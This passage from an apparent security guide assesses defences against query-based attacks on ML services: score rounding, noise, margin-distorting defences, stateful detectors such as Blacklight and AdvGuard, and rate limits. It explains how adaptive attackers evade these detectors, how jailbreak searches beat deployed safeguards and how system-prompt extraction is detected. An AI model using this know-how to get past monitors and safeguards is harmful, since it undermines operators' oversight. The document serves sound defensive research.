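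An operator can also limit how many values a user collects for one prompt. Stealing the layer requires at least as many logits per prompt as the hidden state has numbers. If each query reveals five logits, a limit of 819 queries with logit bias per prompt yields 4,095, one too few for a hidden state of 4,096. The limit must not depend on the model's real size, or it would reveal that size. Carlini and colleagues add that the operator would have to store every user's queries and pool them across accounts, which creates a privacy risk. The limit also does little against a search, which changes the prompt at almost every step and needs only one value per prompt.

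### Rounding

Rounding a score to two decimals hides a rise from 0.741 to 0.744 but not one from 0.741 to 0.761. An attacker can make several small changes before checking the score again, or adjust the input until the true score lies just below 0.745, where a tiny improvement turns 0.74 into 0.75. The rounded score then works like a label with about a hundred boundaries instead of one.

Rounding a token's probability hides differences between small values that rounding its logarithm would preserve. Suppose an attacker's change raises the probability from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Rounded to two decimals, the probability is 0.00 both times, but the logprob rises from −9.21 to −6.91. Rounding the probability therefore hides the attacker's progress in the early part of a search, which takes most of the work. Most developers who use confidence scores would hardly notice, but anyone who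 studies rare events or calculates the loss on a long text would lose data they need.

### Adding noise

Random noise has the opposite weakness to rounding, because repetition removes it. Suppose the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The average of n answers to the same input has noise of

0.05 / √n

so after 100 repeats it is down to 0.005. The last column shows how often an attacker would correctly pick the better of two inputs whose true scores differ by 0.01, if the noise follows a normal distribution.

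| Answers averaged per input | Noise left | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.016 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | Almost 100% |

If the operator doubles the noise, the attacker must average four times as many queries to get the same accuracy. An honest user, who normally queries once, gets twice the error. An attacker may also skip averaging, since a search with enough queries can make progress when only 56 per cent of its choices are correct.

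Noise can also undo rounding. A score of 0.743 rounded to one decimal is always 0.7. If the service adds noise before rounding, some returned scores become 0.8 and a few become 0.6, and their average is about 0.743. An operator who wants both rounding and noise should round first, although averaging will still recover the rounded value.

To stop an attacker from averaging out the noise by repeating a query, the operator can calculate the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same noise. The attacker can then average the scores of near-identical inputs, for example with one pixel changed slightly, because the true score hardly changes between them but the noise does. The operator could give similar inputs similar noise, but that noise nearly cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another, which leaves the difference the attacker needs.

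Experiments on image classifiers suggest that noise slows attacks without stopping them. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to ResNet-50's logits reduced the success rate of Square Attack, a random search with coloured squares, from 99.5 to 83.5 per cent. The noise also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 1.7 per cent, because it sometimes changed the answer.

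### Delaying and pooling results

Delaying scores slows an attacker who needs each result to choose the next input, although it removes no information. If scores arrive once a day, a search of 500 consecutive steps takes 500 days. The attacker can shorten the search by sending many candidates at once. For example, 20 rounds of 1,000 candidates would take 20 days. Delay does not slow an attacker in this way if all the queries can be planned in advance, as in the theft of the final layer. It suits evaluations and training reports better than a mail filter, which has to act at once, or a developer trying to fix a fault.

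Pooling returns one average for several inputs, as Google's fine-tuning service did after its fix. An attacker who controls the whole pool can still change one input at a time and see how the average changes. The operator can prevent this by mixing in inputs from other customers or by rounding the average, but honest users then can't tell which of their inputs caused a problem.

### Dashed Line Defense

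Some recent defences distort the score to mislead an attacker's search without changing the model's answer. They alter the *margin*, the difference between the scores of the top class and the runner-up. An attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

An earlier defence of this kind, AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), divided the possible margins into intervals and reversed the direction within each, so that an improvement looked like a setback. An attacker could beat it by looking for setbacks instead. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tried to mislead attackers searching in either direction. They cut each interval into narrow strips and alternate between two formulas. With their settings, the intervals are 6 wide and the strips 0.12. For a true margin m between 0 and 6, the displayed margin is

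1.8 + 0.7m in one set of strips

1.8 − 0.3m in the other

Higher intervals repeat the pattern. Here are five neighbouring values:

| True margin | Displayed margin |
|---|---|
| 3.06 | 0.88 |
| 2.94 | 3.86 |
| 2.82 | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | 3.69 |
| 2.58 | 1.03 |

An attacker at 2.94 who finds an input at 2.82 sees a large improvement and accepts it. From there, 2.70 and 2.58 look worse, while a step back to 3.06 looks better. The attacker is stuck unless a single change is large enough to reach another interval.

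Fu and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers with versions of Square Attack, using 1,000 images that each classifier had labelled correctly and up to 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the percentage of images that WideResNet-50, one of the three classifiers, still labelled correctly after the attack. AAA has a linear version and a later, wavy one.

| Attacker's rule | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, wavy | Dashed Line |
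|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Also accept half of the setbacks | 36.4 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |

*Simulated annealing* at first accepts most steps that worsen its result, then accepts fewer as the search continues. It was the most effective of the four methods against Dashed Line Defense, but the defence still kept accuracy at 60.9 per cent on one classifier. The lowest accuracies on the other two classifiers were 66.3 and 81.4 per cent.

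The annealing attack did almost as badly without the defence, leaving 58.1 per cent. At its starting settings it accepts 96 per cent of candidates that are one point worse, so it makes little use of the score and resembles a random-signal control. The defence therefore seems to have made the scores nearly useless to these four attackers.

An attacker who knows the settings could do much better, because the two formulas never give the same result for margins above zero. In the first interval, a displayed margin above 1.8 must come from the first formula and one below 1.8 from the second. The attacker can then reverse that formula to recover the original margin. A displayed 3.69 gives (3.69 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 2.70, and 0.95 gives (1.8 − 0.95) / 0.3, or about 2.8. This works in every interval, so the displayed score contains almost all the information in the original. Fu and colleagues did not test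 this attack. Keeping the settings secret would help only until someone worked them out, perhaps by changing an image gradually and noting where the displayed margin jumps.

They also considered choosing between the formulas at random, but rejected this because an attacker could repeat a request until both results appeared. They calculated that this takes five queries on average when the formulas are equally likely. The correct average is three, because each query after the first has a 50% chance of giving the other result.

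The paper's mathematical guarantee covers only the random version and an attacker who accepts only improvements. If each step changes the margin by less than 0.5 and the starting margin is at least 6, that attacker's chance of success is at most 1 in 2,048. In the experiment on WideResNet-50, an attacker using the same rule succeeded on 27.7 per cent of images against the fixed version. Many images therefore probably did not meet these conditions.

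Honest users get a much less accurate score. If the scores are logits and only two classes matter, a margin of 5.94 means 99.7 per cent confidence, but the defence displays 0.02, which means about 50 per cent. Fu and colleagues recommend wide intervals only where exact scores are less important, and in those cases an operator could often return no score at all.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues' *Gradient Confusion Defense* chooses the distortion separately for each input. The service first calculates how each logit would respond to small changes in the input, which gives the direction in which an attacker should move. It then looks for probabilities that would steer the attacker as far as possible from that direction without changing the top class. The absolute changes in the probabilities should add up to no more than 0.5. For ImageNet, the service adjusts only 20 of the 1,000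 probabilities to save time.

On a classifier of small photographs from CIFAR-10, gradient confusion reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.4 to 30.7 per cent, while AAA reduced it to 43.4 per cent. AAA was more effective on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier with a different design, where it reduced the same attack's success rate to 26.7 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent for gradient confusion.

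The team then tested two adaptive attackers on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten answers to each input and succeeded on 24.0 per cent of images. The other, Pendulum, reversed direction when progress stalled and succeeded on 30.1 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent against AAA. The paper treats 30.1 per cent as the worst case, but the ordinary attack had already succeeded on 33.8 per cent. Averaging was a poor test because the defence always gives the same answer to the same input, so nine of every ten queries were wasted. A stronger test would use an attacker who knows how the service chooses its distortion and tries to estimate the original scores.

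It is also unclear why the defence works so well. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the misleading direction differed from the true one by only about 25 to 28 degrees on average. The paper's analysis implies that an error of that size should make an attacker misjudge at least 15 per cent of very small random changes, which would leave most judgements correct. Square Attack makes larger changes, though, and the scores may jump between neighbouring inputs in ways that the angle doesn't capture.

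The defence leaves accuracy unchanged but makes each answer take about 15 per cent longer. On ImageNet, the changes in probability added up to 0.58 on average, slightly above the intended limit. About 29 percentage points therefore moved between classes, so a confidence of 95 per cent could appear as 66 per cent. Adding noise to the logits caused less than half as much distortion.

### Attacks that ignore the score

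Both defences are designed to leave the label unchanged. Their main limitation is therefore that an attacker who reads only the label sees what an undefended model would show. Fu and colleagues say that their method neither helps nor hinders such attacks.

After 1,000 label-only queries on ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack's median pixel change was just above 0.05, the limit used in the two teams' main tests, so at that limit it would have succeeded on somewhat less than half of the images. The images and networks differ, but label-only attacks may well do as much damage as the score-based attacks that still get past these defences.

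A defence that preserves labels can at best reduce the attacker to label-only feedback. Removing the score does the same without giving honest users false numbers. Distortion makes sense mainly where customers need some score but can tolerate large errors in it. Both papers tested only image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about language models, whose sampled answers reveal probabilities even when the service distorts the logprobs.

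### The case for returning scores

Honest users often need the same information as an attacker. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of, say, 80 per cent are right. Developers check calibration before they set rules such as sending every answer below 90 per cent to a person. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, which announced logprobs for business customers in 2025, recommends them for classification, for autocomplete and for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents. Customers of fine-tuning services need training losses to detect overfitting.

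Removing these outputs also means that outside auditors need more queries. To check whether an update raised the probability of a harmful answer from 1.4 to 2.0 per cent, an auditor would need 3,300 answers from each version, just as an attacker would. Open outputs also help researchers find flaws. *Fun-tuning* worked out what Google's training loss measured because another Google service returned logprobs.

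Unannounced changes can also cause problems for users. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that requests for two or more alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and some later models. They could not tell whether OpenAI had withdrawn the feature or broken it. An operator who restricts an output should announce the change and return an error that names the unsupported setting.

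### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

The three companies have made different choices.

| Provider | Logprobs | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 alternatives per token on some models, only with reasoning off | −100 to 100, but support varies by model |
| Google | Chosen token and up to 20 candidates, on its business platform | Offered before the 2024 fixes; unclear for current models |
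| Anthropic | Ignores the setting | Ignores the setting |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from a request unless *reasoning effort*, the setting for how much the model works through a problem before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none" and so return no logprobs, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. The guide gives no reason for the rule, which may have more to do with how reasoning models work than with security. An attacker can still use logprobs from the smaller models to develop an attack and then try it on Astra, as with any surrogate.

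OpenAI also lets customers choose whether its moderation check returns a score or blocks the content. A company that builds a product on this check can use the scores internally without passing them to its users. OpenAI adds random characters to streamed answers by default to hide the size of each piece. This protects against someone watching the network, but the customer still receives the full text.

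Google's reference for its business platform describes the logprob of each chosen token and a list of the most likely candidates. LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidates. A newer Google interface may not offer them. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, a developer reports that the settings were gone after they switched to it. Google has also tried limiting the feature instead of removing it. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, another developer reports reaching Gemini 1.5's daily maximum for requests with logprobs after three calls, a limit low enough to leave honest users with almost no access.

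Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes how Claude handles requests sent through OpenAI's software. These requests can include logprobs or logit bias settings, but the settings have no effect. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any *temperature* below 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Without low temperatures, two answers to the same request may differ, which adds noise to attacks that compare answers but also makes results harder for honest users to reproduce. Neither restriction stops an attacker from asking the model to compare two inputs.

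### Richer access for vetted users

An operator can keep detailed scores out of the public interface and offer them only to auditors, researchers and customers with a clear need. Carlini and colleagues set a good precedent when they extracted the final layer of an OpenAI model with the company's permission. They deleted the data afterwards, and OpenAI could fix the flaw.

Vetting has risks. Someone may steal an approved account, and an attack developed with detailed scores will often work on the public version of the same model. The operator should therefore give each approved user a separate key with a stated purpose and an expiry date, and log their requests. Approval also tends to favour large institutions, so independent researchers need a way to apply and a deadline for the operator's reply.

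Some users do not need individual scores. To check calibration, an auditor could submit 1,000 questions with known answers and receive a table showing how often the model was right at each level of confidence. The operator would have to set a minimum number of questions for each row and refuse repeated tests that differ by only one question, because subtracting one table from the other could reveal that question's score.

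## Limiting and monitoring repeated queries

Restricting an output reduces what an attacker learns from each query. An operator can also limit the number of queries or look for queries that seem to belong to a search. A single query rarely reveals a search. One photograph of a dog is an ordinary input for an image classifier, but 500 almost identical photographs suggest that someone is testing small changes.

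An attacker searching for a successful input keeps modifying the best one so far, so the queries resemble one another. Many lie close to a decision boundary, where a slight change would alter the model's answer. A filter under attack also usually refuses a much larger share of the attacker's requests than of other users'. *Stateful detection* looks for such patterns by comparing each request with earlier ones. It cannot detect an attack developed entirely on a surrogate model, because the operator sees only the final attempt.

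### Setting up a detector

An operator who wants to detect searches has to work through five steps:

1. Choose what to store. The operator can keep whole queries, shorter descriptions of them or only *hashes* (codes computed from the data that are hard to reverse), for each account separately or for all accounts together.
2. Define similarity. Two copies of a photograph can differ in every pixel and still look the same, and two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words.
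3. Set a threshold. The operator runs the detector on ordinary traffic and picks the strictest setting that produces a tolerable number of false alarms.
4. Decide on a response, such as rejecting the query, banning the account or asking a person to look at it.
5. Test the detector against an adaptive attacker, who will try to disguise the queries.

Detectors differ mainly in how they represent a query before comparing it, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

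### Similarity within one account

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built an early detector for attacks on a classifier of small photographs that returns only labels. A neural network converts each photograph into 256 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to rotated or brightened copies of the same picture. The detector uses these numbers to calculate each new photograph's average distance from the 50 most similar ones sent by the same account. If the average falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account. The team set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of the classifier's training images, sent in random order, would set off an alarm.

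Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one set off 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377. The attacker loses an account with each alarm, so fooling the classifier once takes that many accounts. Both attacks caused about one alarm every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier photographs and starts afresh after each alarm.

The team then disguised the attacker's photographs before sending them. The best disguise reduced the number of alarms to 97, and the attack still succeeded 76 per cent of the time. The same attack set off only 12 alarms, about an eighth as many, when the detector measured similarity by comparing raw pixels instead of the network's numbers.

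An attacker with a single account would have to wait until the detector deletes earlier queries. If it keeps them for 100 hours, avoiding 97 alarms takes more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can displace the old ones by submitting unrelated photographs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimate that these extra queries would raise the cost of an attack from about $20 to $1,500, at the $1.50 per thousand queries that Google then charged for image recognition.

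### Fingerprints shared across accounts

A detector that watches each account separately does little to stop an attacker who can open accounts cheaply. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares every query with recent queries from all accounts. It reduces each image to a fingerprint to make the comparison fast enough.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear. It then arranges the values in a row and slides a window along it, computing a hash at each position with a secret random number. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint and rejects the query if more than 25 of them match those in any stored fingerprint. A photograph of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 values fits in 3,053 positions. Changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, which on average alters less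 than one of the 50 in the fingerprint.

Blacklight detected every attack in tests with five attacks on four classifiers. It flagged four of the attacks within two to seven queries on average, and the slower Boundary Attack within 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the same kind of test, the detector from 2019 flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the attack queries, and attackers who kept switching accounts succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time.

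Blacklight rejects queries instead of banning accounts because an honest user then loses only one answer to a false alarm. Rejection stops an attack only if the detector catches nearly all of the attacker's queries. Blacklight deletes its stored query fingerprints every day to save space. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next deletion would need about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks.

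The threshold matters more when an attacker can make larger changes. With changes four times the usual limit, Blacklight detected only 40 per cent of Boundary Attacks. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised this to 95 per cent, but false alarms rose from almost none to 0.74 per cent. Detection of HopSkipJumpAttack stayed at 40 per cent with either setting.

The usual false-alarm rate, below 0.1 per cent, was measured on standard datasets that contain few similar images. Real customers may send the same popular image from different accounts, or resend an image after a lost connection, and Blacklight would reject the second copy. An operator can avoid this for exact copies by returning the earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information.

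### Adding the sequence of scores

A security camera also produces long runs of similar pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) try to separate such runs from attacks by using the classifier's scores. Their system first collects similar queries, much as Blacklight does. Once it has at least 15, it tracks the score of the class that the classifier assigned to the first picture. In an attack, each picture depends on earlier results, so this score tends to drift. Lee, Fang and Chang expect it to vary without a pattern in pictures from a camera. The system uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to measure whether later scores are related to earlier ones.

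The team tested the system on 100 runs of 50 queries of each kind. The table shows how many runs each detector flagged on ImageNet.

| Type of run | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | With the sequence of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

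Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but made it miss more than half of the attacks. Using the scores avoided that trade-off, at least on these runs. It is less clear how well this would work on other cameras. The score for a slowly changing scene, such as a street at dusk, might drift too. An honest developer who improves a picture step by step would also look much like an attacker.

A second test mixed attacks into a stream of 7,000 harmless pictures. On ImageNet, the new system caught an average of 100 per cent of the attack queries, with a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent. Blacklight caught 91 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent. The paper defines the false-alarm rate in two ways, as the share of harmless queries that the system flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. By the first definition, 6 per cent would mean 420 false alarms.

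Waiting for 15 similar queries also gives a fast attacker time to finish. Square Attack, for example, needed a median of only 11 queries on ResNet-50. An operator could reject near-copies immediately and use the sequence of scores only to decide whether to ban the account, but this would also reject most queries from customers with cameras, whose consecutive frames look alike.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

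An attacker can use a detector's responses to guide the search for an adversarial input, because a rejection means that a query was too similar to an earlier one and an answer means that it was different enough. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) adapted six standard attacks to use this information. Against four detectors, including Blacklight and the one from 2019, the most successful adapted attacks raised the success rate from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. The detectors ran throughout, and the attacker did not need to know which one the service used. Several modified versions of the detectors also failed to stop the attacks.

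Chen, Carlini and Wagner had anticipated such a leak and suggested delaying the ban on a flagged account, for example until its number of queries next reaches a power of two, such as 64 or 128. If no account sends more than 2²⁰ queries, a ban can then come at only 21 moments, so it reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4, bits about the detector. The team estimates that an immediate ban reveals about 5.6 bits. The reduction is modest, and the attacker may get up to twice as many queries from each account. A service that rejects individual queries cannot use this delay, because it has to answer or reject each one at once.

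Later detectors did much better against the same adapted attacks. *AdvQDet* (2024) detected all six within three queries on average and reduced their success to zero. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and evaluates the resulting structure as a whole. An attacker who tries many variations on one picture, then moves to a better picture and varies that, produces a branching tree, even if each query differs enough from the others to pass a simple threshold. The adapted attacks succeeded 4.08 per cent of the time against this detector, compared with 77.63 per cent against Blacklight, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of harmless queries.

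These results show that the published attack no longer works well, but they don't rule out a better adaptation. The attack adjusts to each detector's rejections, but it was designed for detectors that compare pairs of queries. An attacker who tried to disguise the tree might do better. The adaptive test by Lee and colleagues is weaker evidence. Their adapted attacks failed completely against their own detector, but they also failed against Blacklight on small photographs, where the original team's attacks had succeeded, so their version was probably less effective.

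### Related prompts in one session

For language models, a detector has to compare the meanings of queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system that does this to try to stop users from extracting an application's hidden instructions. An attacker may ask about the instructions in many different ways, none of which looks suspicious alone.

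AdvGuard first checks each prompt separately and blocks obvious attacks. It then compares the prompt's meaning with those of earlier prompts in the session, much as SecMAS compares agents' replies, and links it to the most similar one if they are similar enough. When a group of linked prompts reaches 30, AdvGuard adds up the similarities within it and tests whether the total is unusually high. If it is, a small neural network examines the pattern of links in the group. If the network detects an attack, AdvGuard refuses the rest of the session.

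When one prompt in ten came from an attacker, AdvGuard caught between 91 and 100 per cent of the attack prompts and wrongly flagged up to 3.4 per cent of the others. Two automated attackers that adapted to the system's replies recovered the exact instructions at most 1 per cent of the time, and a passage containing them at most 9 per cent of the time. The check takes about 33 milliseconds per prompt.

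Until a group reaches 30 prompts, only the check on single prompts provides protection. The honest conversations in the tests averaged between 4 and 12 turns, so they provide little evidence about honest users who spend an afternoon rewording one document. The system also does not address attackers who spread their prompts over several accounts, and its results apply only to hidden instructions, not to jailbreaks in general.

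In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that knowing only whether each query was flagged was enough to guide a successful search against safeguards deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The search took about 660,000 queries for Anthropic and about 800,000 for OpenAI, on accounts exempt from bans. They conclude that providers need to monitor batches of requests as well as single ones, because such a search triggers a very large number of flags.

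### False alarms among a million accounts

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose ten of a service's million accounts belong to attackers. A detector that catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest accounts would flag about ten attackers and 1,000 honest accounts.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | About 10 |
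| Honest users | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in 100 is real, so a service that banned every flagged account would lose about 1,000 honest customers to stop ten attackers. True and false alarms would be equally common only if the detector flagged just one honest account in 100,000.

A second check is usually easier to build than a detector that accurate. If it confirms 90 per cent of the flagged attackers and clears 99 per cent of the flagged honest users, about nine attackers and ten honest users remain, few enough for a person to review carefully. The second check needs different evidence, such as payment records or the share of refused requests, because another measure of similarity would probably make the same mistakes.

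Researchers often report false alarms per query, which can make a detector seem safer than it is. If each harmless query has a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, an honest account that sends 1,000 queries has a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one. A service that bans accounts at the first alarm would ban most honest customers who send that many queries. The share of prompts that come from attackers also matters. If only one prompt in 10,000 came from an attacker, a system with AdvGuard's highest false-alarm rate would flag about 340 honest prompts for each attack prompt.

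### Rate limits, prices and bans

Operators usually set rate limits to protect their computers from overload, and these limits hardly slow an attack. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, an attack using 1,000 label-only queries takes 33 seconds. A limit of 100 queries a day would extend it to ten days, but few businesses could work within that limit. Raising prices enough to deter attackers would also burden honest customers, many of whom spend more in a day than 1,000 queries cost.

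A limit on refused requests affects honest users much less. Suppose a search takes 500,000 queries, the filter refuses half of them, and the provider bans an account after 100 refusals. The attacker then uses up 2,500 accounts. At $2 per account, that costs $5,000, perhaps more than the queries themselves cost. Safety researchers and content moderators may also reach 100 refusals, so they need a way to register in advance.

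Bans work only to the extent that the provider can tell people apart. Requiring a verified phone number or payment card makes each account more expensive to open, but some honest users have neither or do not want to identify themselves. The provider can instead give new accounts low query limits and raise the limits gradually, which delays an attacker who has just opened hundreds of accounts.

A shared store of fingerprints can link queries from the same search across different accounts because the queries resemble one another. This method fails if an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts that have little in common. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that such attacks helped with tasks that leading models refuse when asked directly, and called stateful defences a promising answer.

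Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, are more pessimistic about attackers whose accounts the provider cannot connect. If three accounts each ask for one part of a task, the provider's records look the same whether one person combines the answers or three strangers never meet. The provider has to treat both cases alike. The tasks in the team's tests had about four parts each. If the provider can block no more than 1 per cent of honest requests for such parts, and cannot tell them from the attacker's, all four parts get through with a probability of

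0.99⁴ = 96 per cent

and the attacker can retry any part that fails. The team tested ten monitoring policies with this limit, and a limit of 0.5 per cent on blocking unrelated requests. Every policy either exceeded the limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that the policies had not seen before, attackers succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at the first attempt.

Monitoring can still help if honest users ask for these parts from long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones. But Sun and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from what the provider blocks. They recommend linking identities more reliably, making new accounts costly or controlling how people use the answers. The first two measures make anonymous use harder.

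### The privacy cost of keeping queries

Chen and colleagues calculated that storing 100 hours of queries from a customer who constantly used Google's full rate limit would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month. Privacy is a bigger concern than the price of storage, especially for language models, because people put medical questions, legal problems and company secrets into prompts.

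An operator can reduce the risk by storing hashes or lists of numbers instead of the queries themselves. Blacklight's fingerprints do not let anyone read the original picture directly, and Blacklight changes its secret random number whenever it deletes the stored fingerprints. But someone who obtains both the secret number and the fingerprints can check whether a customer sent a particular picture. For text, an operator who stores only hashes or lists of numbers may also be unable to tell a real alarm from a false one, since a reviewer has to read the prompts to tell the difference. In the example with a million accounts, reviewers without a second check would read the prompts of about 1,000 honest people to find ten attackers.

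The operator should keep readable queries only for flagged accounts, delete them after a fixed period and record who looks at them. It should also tell users that it compares their queries, and let anyone it bans appeal to a person.

A store shared across accounts can also reveal one customer's activity to another. If a service rejects a photograph the first time someone sends it, the sender may infer that another customer recently sent nearly the same one. An employer could use such rejections to check whether a leaked document had reached the service, which could put a journalist's source at risk. Keeping a separate store for each account prevents this, but it lets an attacker start afresh with every new account.
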